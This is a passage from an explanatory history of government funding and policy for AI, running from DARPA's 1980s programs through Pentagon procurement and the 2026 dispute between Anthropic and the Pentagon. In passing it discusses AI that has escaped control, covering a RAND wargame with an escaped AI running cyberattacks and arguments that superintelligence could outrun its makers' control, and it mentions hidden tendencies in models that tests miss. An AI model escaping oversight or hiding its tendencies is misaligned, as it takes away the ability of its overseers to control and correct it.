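Calling their work "speech recognition" or "planning software" instead of "artificial intelligence" helped researchers keep their funding. It probably also made officials too pessimistic about AI, because they associated the term with the failures of the 1980s but not with these successes.

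### The 1988 neural network study

From October 1987 to February 1988, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a study for DARPA on whether neural networks deserved substantial funding. The participants compared existing networks with animal brains by counting connections and how many of them could be active each second. By these measures, the machines of the time ranked with very simple creatures. The participants recommended a major research program.

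Some officials were enthusiastic about neural networks. Jasper Lupo, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb." The agency discussed spending nearly $400 million over eight years and committed about $33 million to a first phase lasting a little over two years. Researchers would test neural networks against established methods on military tasks such as recognizing targets and sonar signals. The full program apparently never went ahead.

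A cautious first phase was reasonable, because DARPA had learned over the previous several years that a promising method might not scale up as planned. But direct comparisons on small problems were also likely to understate the potential of neural networks, whose main advantage turned out to be that they keep improving with more data and computing power.

Even at that size, one network, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon, successfully steered the Navlab vehicle using images of only 30 by 32 pixels. DARPA partly funded ALVINN, which learned from a few minutes of human driving by adjusting its connections until its steering matched the driver's.

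### CALO

In 2003 DARPA returned to machine intelligence with a program to build office assistants that learned from their users. The largest project was CALO, led by SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute. It cost about $150 million over five years and involved some 300 researchers. CALO was supposed to sort email, schedule meetings and prepare documents.

DARPA's testing had improved since the speech program of the 1970s. Each year, evaluators asked two versions of CALO the same questions, one that had learned during weeks of office use and one that had not. The difference in their scores showed how much the learning had helped.

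No general assistant came into wide military use, but SRI founded a company, Siri, that drew on the work. Apple bought Siri in 2010 and put its assistant on the iPhone the next year. Siri's speech recognition came from Nuance, which also had roots in SRI and in DARPA's speech research. The military had paid for much of the science behind Apple's product.

CALO was an exception to DARPA's general direction. In 2005 the agency told Congress that its funding for university computer science had fallen from $214 million in fiscal 2001 to $123 million in 2004, although its total spending on the field had risen slightly. More of the money was going to companies and to projects with short deadlines, which made it harder for researchers to pursue an unfashionable idea for ten years.

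### The driving contests

Congress was more optimistic than the researchers. In 2000 it passed a defense law that set a goal for one-third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA, which had no vehicle close to doing this, offered prizes to anyone who could build one that drove itself.

| Date | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | None of 15 vehicles finished; Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, at 7.3 miles |
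| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finished; Stanford won in 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets with traffic, on a closed air base | 6 of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon won in 4 hours 10 minutes |

Stanley, Stanford's winning car in 2005, overcame the problem with changing light that had defeated the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Its lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 meters ahead, which on their own would have limited the car to 25 miles an hour. Its computers recorded the color of ground that the lasers had found to be smooth, then searched the camera image for the same colors farther ahead. They updated the colors continually as the light changed, so the car could detect clear road in the distance and speed up.

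The contests drew heavily on Strategic Computing. William Whittaker, who had helped start Navlab, led Carnegie Mellon's teams, and Gwern calls the vehicles of the 1980s direct ancestors of those in the races. The timing also supports the view that DARPA set its original goal too early. At the usual rate of progress in chips, the computer the 1983 planners wanted for their scout would have arrived between 1995 and 2006. Stanley drove more than four times as far as the scout was supposed to, but it drove on desert roads and followed a route DARPA had supplied in advance.

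DARPA paid only $5.5 million in prizes, though the events and grants to some teams cost more. The prizes let it support many approaches without guessing which would work. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams to develop self-driving cars. By 2015 those cars were driving on public streets, while the military was far short of Congress's goal that one-third of its ground combat vehicles be unmanned.

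### Who paid for neural networks

The US Navy helped pay for the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each connection in a modern neural network should change to reduce an error. Hinton left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on military funding.

Others paid for many of the important steps that followed. AT&T's Bell Laboratories supported Yann LeCun's networks for reading handwritten checks. German public money supported the LSTM, a 1997 network with a memory that later improved speech recognition and translation. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave Hinton's circle a few hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly to let them meet and work together. Video game players paid for the most expensive part by buying the kind of graphics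 chips that researchers later used to train their networks.

The Pentagon's total spending on neural networks is hard to establish because the work was scattered among programs with other names. Apart from the $33 million that followed the 1988 study, DARPA supported LeCun's work on robot vision in the 2000s and spent tens of millions of dollars on chips that imitated neurons. In 2009, three years before most of the computer industry took notice, it invited proposals for a program called Deep Learning, after the new name for networks with many layers. The program funded LeCun's and Andrew Ng's groups. All these sums were large for the field, though small by the Pentagon's standards.

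### Whether the state could have hurried deep learning

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the next best entry. According to Gwern, who cites Hinton, such networks had failed in the 1980s because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had made some poor technical choices.

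A rough calculation shows how long the lack of speed was decisive. The 2012 network learned from 1.2 million photographs, went through them about 90 times, and needed roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations for each photograph on each pass. That comes to about 430 quadrillion operations, which would have taken:

- 16 months to 7 years on the Connection Machine of 1988, at 2 billion to 10 billion operations a second
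- about 5 days on the machine at Sandia National Laboratories that reached Squires's goal of a trillion operations a second in late 1996
- 5 to 6 days on the two graphics cards that the students actually used in 2012

The US government therefore owned a fast enough computer sixteen years early. The machine suited neural networks, whose training is mostly arithmetic that many processors can share, far better than it suited the expert systems that Strategic Computing had favored.

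But the Sandia machine cost $55 million, and the graphics cards cost about $500 each. Researchers train many networks that fail before they find a good design, and no laboratory would have given them a weapons computer for months to do that. The photographs also did not exist in usable form. Those in the 2012 collection came from the web, and tens of thousands of people paid online labeled them. Intelligence agencies did have large archives of reconnaissance pictures and analysts who could have labeled them, so a determined government might have found a substitute.

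No funder could plausibly have produced deep learning in the 1980s. From the late 1990s, a state might have sped up its development by several years by buying researchers more computing power and data. But its officials would have needed much more faith in neural networks than most AI researchers had, since simpler methods often outperformed neural networks then. Officials mostly got their skepticism from the experts, and it was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

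Because of its low expectations, the state probably lost more in expertise than in time. When the results came, the people who understood them worked at a few universities, and companies were the first to hire them. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' company within six months of the contest.

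## What governments have said about advanced AI, 2016–2026

In an October 2016 report on the future of AI, the Obama White House wrote that experts in private industry believed general AI, meaning a system that at least matches people across the full range of mental tasks, "will not be achieved for at least decades." The federal committee behind the report agreed. Nine years later, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence," or AGI.

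The 2016 forecast had a rough date and a stated source, so people can check it. Officials have seldom given a date or a source since then. They have mostly set goals or argued for spending, and readers have to guess what officials expect machines to do.

### AlphaGo and China's goals for 2030

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China, and the authorities blocked live coverage there. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for a "new generation" of AI. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment."

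The State Council had named AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the comparison gives AlphaGo too much credit. Four Chinese agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and Chinese officials also studied the Obama administration's reports. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent for leaders who already wanted it, much as alarm about Japan helped Robert Kahn get money for a program he already had in mind.

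The 2017 plan set these goals:

| Year | Standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major advances in theory; world leader in some technologies and uses | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World leader in theory, technology and uses | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

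China's planners set dated targets for the country's rank in AI and the industry's revenue, whereas Japan's planners had promised machines with particular abilities, such as translating with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. A country can meet targets like China's by selling many facial recognition cameras, without building anything that reasons like a person. The Chinese planners' main argument was that other major countries had made AI a national strategy and that China had to keep up.

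### What Chinese leaders expect now

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the next month Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. English translations usually give the term as "artificial general intelligence," but it can also mean "general-purpose AI," which describes any chatbot. Its use alone therefore does not show that China's leaders expect machines to match people.

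William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued for years, based on Chinese research papers and official documents, that China is serious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They point to work on brain-inspired computing and on AI that learns from its physical surroundings, which Americans focused on language models might overlook. Some company founders are also open about the goal. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek built a model that startled American investors in January 2025, has called AGI the company's aim and attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping that February.

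Statements by China's leaders mostly concern the wide use of AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. That July he asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which gives no date for AGI but calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

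The evidence for the adoption view is better because it comes from the people who set the budget. Hannas and Chang rely more on researchers and local governments, and American analysts of Soviet cybernetics went wrong by mistaking scientists' enthusiasm for state policy. But leaders who expected AGI would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Putting AI in every factory also requires many of the same chips, power stations and engineers as pursuing AGI, so Chinese leaders do not have to choose between them yet.

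### From "AI-ready" to a Manhattan Project

The American equivalent of China's 2017 plan came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends continued. It wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and federal spending on nondefense AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

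The commission supported this conditional forecast about a rival with comparisons of skilled workers, research and chip manufacturing. It mostly discussed existing kinds of AI. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all stood to gain if the government bought more computing. These executives also knew the technology better than most officials did, as DARPA's researchers had in 1983.

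In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a stricter standard than most. Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear executive branch contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating.

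The commissioners made this their first recommendation but gave no date for AGI and little evidence that China's government had a similar program. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out within a day or so, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Some Chinese companies were, but the commission needed to show that the Chinese state was too.

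The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less encouraging than it sounds. The project's physicists knew from experiments that splitting uranium released energy, and they could calculate roughly what a bomb required. Nobody has a comparable theory of AGI. The project's founders also feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The United States had acted on an exaggerated belief about its rival, and the bomb still worked because American beliefs about the physics were correct.

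### Whether racing makes sense

Schmidt opposed a Manhattan Project for AI four months after the commission proposed it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that China would notice such a project and act against it rather than let the United States build a machine that could dominate China. It might steal the technology or sabotage the data centers. The three still wanted the United States to compete by controlling chips and building up its own industry.

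In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race to build superintelligence. Countries race on the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that the stronger this reason for racing is, the more dangerous the race becomes. The country falling behind would have a strong motive to attack before the leader finishes, and a system powerful enough to defeat a great power may also be too powerful for its makers to control.

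They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will also hold back, and races only out of fear. Two governments in this position can therefore stop racing if each can check that the other is holding back. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

The argument works only if both governments believe the winner might lose control of the machine. If one thinks its engineers can manage it, that government is back in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. Compliance is also hard to verify, because a government can see a data center by satellite but not what the computers inside are training. These are serious difficulties for a treaty, but they do not make an uncontrolled race safer.

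### How soon, and how much the best model matters

Ben Buchanan, President Joe Biden's White House adviser on AI, gave an unusually direct forecast in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein. He said he disliked the term AGI but expected systems that fit it within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's second term. He also said that AI, unlike earlier revolutionary technologies, had not grown out of Defense Department funding. Buchanan's successors depend more on companies that gain value from predictions of AGI than officials did in 1983, when they could learn much of what DARPA's researchers knew by asking the agency that paid them.

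David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took nearly the opposite view that August. He wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance and no company was pulling away. But a narrow gap between companies is weak evidence of how fast all of them were improving.

A third view is that being first matters less than either man supposed. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained lasting power from past industrial revolutions more by spreading a general technology through the economy than by inventing it first. On this view, governments should focus on training engineers and getting ordinary companies to use AI. Schmidt moved toward this position. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu urged Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over superhuman AI and noted how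 widely China was using existing AI.

Ding studied technologies such as electricity, which could not improve themselves. His history is a good guide unless AI comes to do most AI research, in which case a small lead might grow quickly and leave little time for diffusion to affect the outcome. Much of the disagreement over national strategy stems from the technical question of whether this will happen, which official plans rarely discuss.

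### The AI Action Plan

Trump's AI policy combined the language of a race with much of the adoption view. His order of January 23, 2025 (reprinted by CustomsMobile) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, which they published that July as *America's AI Action Plan*.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once." It listed more than 90 actions, including speeding up permits for data centers, exporting American AI and removing regulations. It did not mention AGI. The closest it came to a forecast was a warning that the most powerful systems might create new national security risks in the near future,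 for example in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The opening is a sales argument, and the advisers offered little evidence for it. In the more practical pages, which hold up better, they made a claim about the present that people can check. They wrote that the obstacle to benefiting from AI was often "limited and slow adoption," especially in large organizations, and no longer a lack of good models.

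The plan had some effect at the Pentagon. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the chief AI office under the department's research chief. He said the move carried out the plan's directive to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). He may have wanted the reorganization anyway, but he could now cite the president's plan as a reason for it.

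Later White House documents kept the theme of dominance and claimed some credit for the country's lead. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains." In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he wrote that the country led the world because of its talented industry and its refusal to overregulate. The fact sheet for that order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), summarized the Action Plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" and left out adoption, the part of the plan with the best evidence behind it.

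Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed a different kind of belief in a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what its makers intend. An official can hold this view while being unsure how good AI will become, but he must have some idea of how badly a misaligned system could behave.

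### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The department was to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one system, and use it to train AI models that help scientists form and test ideas. Its subjects would include nuclear fusion, new materials, biotechnology and chips.

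The order set deadlines, though it did not make AGI a goal. The department had 60 days to name at least 20 scientific problems, 90 days to list the computers available, and 270 days, or until late August 2026, to show the system working on at least one of the problems. Robert Cooper, then the director of DARPA, had similarly insisted on dated promises in 1983. But a first demonstration on only one of the problems is an easy target, and DARPA's self-driving scout passed several demonstrations before the agency canceled it.

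The Energy Department's larger aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade will be hard to test, because nobody agrees on how to measure research productivity. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, but his order brought no new money, so the resemblance was mainly rhetorical for now.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

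Congress has used more careful language than the commission or the president. The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, would have required the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee." In the defense act that became law on December 18, Congress changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among the committee's duties. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

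The law names thirteen senior officials as members. The deputy defense secretary is to lead them together with the military's second-highest officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and limiting the risks of AI more advanced than any that exists
- analyze which technologies might lead to AGI, including AI agents, brain-like chips and methods from cognitive science
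- assess what rivals might do with AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI
- plan how commanders could override AI systems
- develop defenses against an enemy's advanced AI

Congress asked officials to prepare for something that might happen, without forecasting that it would. The word "any" leaves open whether a rival is pursuing AGI. The list of technologies also avoids a mistake DARPA's planners made in the 1980s, when they bet heavily on expert systems and discounted neural networks. However, the law defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee must first decide what AGI means.

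The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to create the committee, which must then meet at least every three months. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met. It may have met privately, since the law does not require the Pentagon to announce meetings. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. The committee must give Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee ceases to exist at the end of 2027.

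Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will hand the work to subordinates who write just enough to satisfy Congress. The law provides no staff or money, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. It lacks the confident forecast and hundreds of millions of dollars that Strategic Computing had, although AGI would matter far more if it arrived. Being wrong would therefore do little harm if AGI is distant, but could do a lot if it is close.

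### Playing through the day after

RAND, a research organization that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, has run exercises to see how officials might reason if AGI seemed near, using a method it developed for nuclear crises. Participants play the president's senior security advisers and face an emergency set a few years in the future. They then return to the present and discuss what preparations would have helped.

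In a scenario called "Robot Insurgency," AI-driven cyberattacks strike the United States, and at first nobody knows whether they come from a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system that has escaped control. The players concentrated on identifying the source because almost every later choice depended on it. A president can threaten a foreign government, but threats have no effect on an escaped AI system, and stopping one might require help from the country the players first suspected.

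Game players do not risk real lives or careers, and the designers assumed from the start that very capable AI existed, so the exercises provide no evidence that AGI is coming. They do show that believing in AGI settles fewer questions than either side of the race debate assumes. Officials who accept the same forecast still need to know who controls the system and whether anyone can stop it. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, makes a related point. For example, a policy that helps a country get a decisive weapon first may also make war more likely.

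### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Trump's order of September 29, 2026, uses "Super Intelligence," or SI, for what a federal statute already calls AI. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, a definition that covers email spam filters.

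The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, or until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI (Dickey, 2026, *AI by any other name?*). Only Congress can put a new definition into the statute. Until it does, agencies will write "SI" in new documents, while laws and old contracts still use "AI."

Trump's executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" makes no forecast, and the reasons for it had little to do with what machines can do. The week before he signed it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. About 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super," and Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs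 Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development." According to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump signed it after a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate accord.

Some of those calls came from Congress. Six days before the order, the Roll Call article *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines that far exceed human abilities. Trump's order used nearly the same name for software that federal employees use every day. Whatever he intended, this makes a ban sound more extreme and makes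 it harder to explain to voters.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments gave their chief AI officers new titles, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026).

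The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. In the announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes" and promised "decisive military superiority across every domain." The first statement is a belief about what the technology can already do, which can be checked against the office's programs, while the promise expresses a wish. The Pentagon added that existing programs, requests for bids and partnerships would continue as before, so the new name did not change what it was buying.

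The public lost some information during the change. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported on November 24 that the office's redesigned website listed only two of its leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the office's main software for following a battle and directing forces.

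## What the Pentagon has bought, 2017–2026

### Project Maven

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a small team, soon known as Project Maven, to develop software that could find objects in drone video. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Work wanted computers to mark the vehicles, people and buildings so that analysts would have more time to work out what the enemy was doing.

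Maven's engineers used neural networks like the one that had won the 2012 photograph contest. They trained the networks on labeled frames of drone footage and sent the first software to units overseas by December 2017. Maven only needed to make an existing method work on new pictures, whereas DARPA's scout vehicle of the 1980s had needed a kind of computer vision that did not yet exist.

Google was one of the suppliers for Project Maven. In the spring of 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter against taking part in "the business of war." In June the company said it would not renew its contract, which ran until the following March, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Google's withdrawal did little to stop Maven because other companies wanted the work. Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons in February 2025.

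The defense software company Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System. The system combines drone video, satellite pictures and intelligence reports on one map, suggests targets, and lets an officer assign a unit to strike them. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for it worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

By then the military knew roughly how accurate Maven was. Officers in the XVIII Airborne Corps, one of its main users, told Bloomberg in 2024 that their analysts correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow, but it could search far more pictures. The Pentagon was paying for speed and accepting more errors, which analysts then had to catch.

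### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The military confirmed that it was using AI but said people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

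One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials cited in the press have blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir maintains there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

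These accounts can all be true. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, the software can work as designed and an officer can still approve the strike. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, though people had longer than that to check each one, since planners must have prepared many of them beforehand and divided the work. But human approval is a weaker safeguard when software produces targets faster than people can check them. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether AI picked out the school, moved it up a list or had nothing to do with it.

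### Prototype contracts and the acceleration strategy

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it had committed $1,999,998, or 1 percent of the maximum, so news reports of "$200 million contracts" were a poor guide to what the companies would receive. The companies' models could already write text and code, but the agreements were for developing military uses for them, so the Pentagon was paying mostly for expected gains.

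In his strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment and started seven projects, including work on drone swarms and on AI agents for planning battles. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services so that suppliers could not add their own restrictions.

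The 30-day rule makes sense only if models improve so fast that a few months matter. The Cipher Brief reported in 2026 that the best openly available Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly three to seven months, but argued that this lead meant little militarily because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use." DARPA's managers had the same trouble moving prototypes into use in the 1980s. Most military AI is also limited by its need for a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

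### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give commercial AI to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three can handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon expects its staff to use ChatGPT for planning, logistics and administrative tasks such as travel forms.

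Of these purchases, GenAI.mil depends least on future progress, because models already do this sort of work in civilian offices. How much it helps is less clear. The Pentagon required personnel to use it and sent technical experts into operational units to fit AI into their routines (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Because use is mandatory, the number of users is weak evidence that they find it useful.

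In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes this as placing advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters." Access alone doesn't show that military decisions have improved, and the White House offered no measure of whether they had. Having eight suppliers was still useful, because the Pentagon had just learned how much trouble it could have with a single supplier.

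### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, while discussing Claude's addition to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

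Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do, and Amodei told the Pentagon so. Its main worry about surveillance was that AI would be too good at it. Agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans, such as location records, but have never had enough staff to assemble it into a picture of millions of people's lives. Anthropic argued that AI makes this possible and that existing law was not written for it. Better models could therefore remove the company's objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen its objection to surveillance.

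Pentagon officials thought the military, under the law and its elected commander, should decide how to use what it buys. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon at the time. But Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and officials may have wanted to keep their options open as the technology improved.

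They also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company creates uncertainty in military operations when it supplies essential AI and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

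### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said that many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk," a label Congress had created mainly to guard against foreign sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

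Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here."

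Judge Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two positions are easier to reconcile than she implied, because a customer who relies heavily on a product has the most to lose if the supplier withdraws it. That risk justifies finding other suppliers, but it is little reason to suspect sabotage. The government's behavior suggests that it did not expect sabotage. In April 2026 White House officials were discussing joint work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use the model.

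### Whether Anthropic could turn Claude off

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also warned that the model might "drift," or get worse as Anthropic added new data.

The evidence contradicted him on both points. Anthropic delivers a finished model whose parameters stay fixed. After delivery, the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The restrictions on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other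 "black box" model.

The government's lawyers fell back on the argument that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version. That risk is harder to rule out because tests can miss a hidden tendency, but it applies to every AI company. The government distinguished Anthropic from the others on the grounds that officials no longer trusted it after it had criticized them in public.

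The Pentagon's optimism about AI made it more dependent on its suppliers. Officials wanted every new Claude model almost as soon as it came out, so they had to rely on whatever Anthropic did in training. If they had expected slow progress, they could have kept one well-tested version for years and worried much less about the next one.

### Opposite rulings under two laws

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin's case concerned a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the law. The Pentagon could still buy AI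 from other companies.

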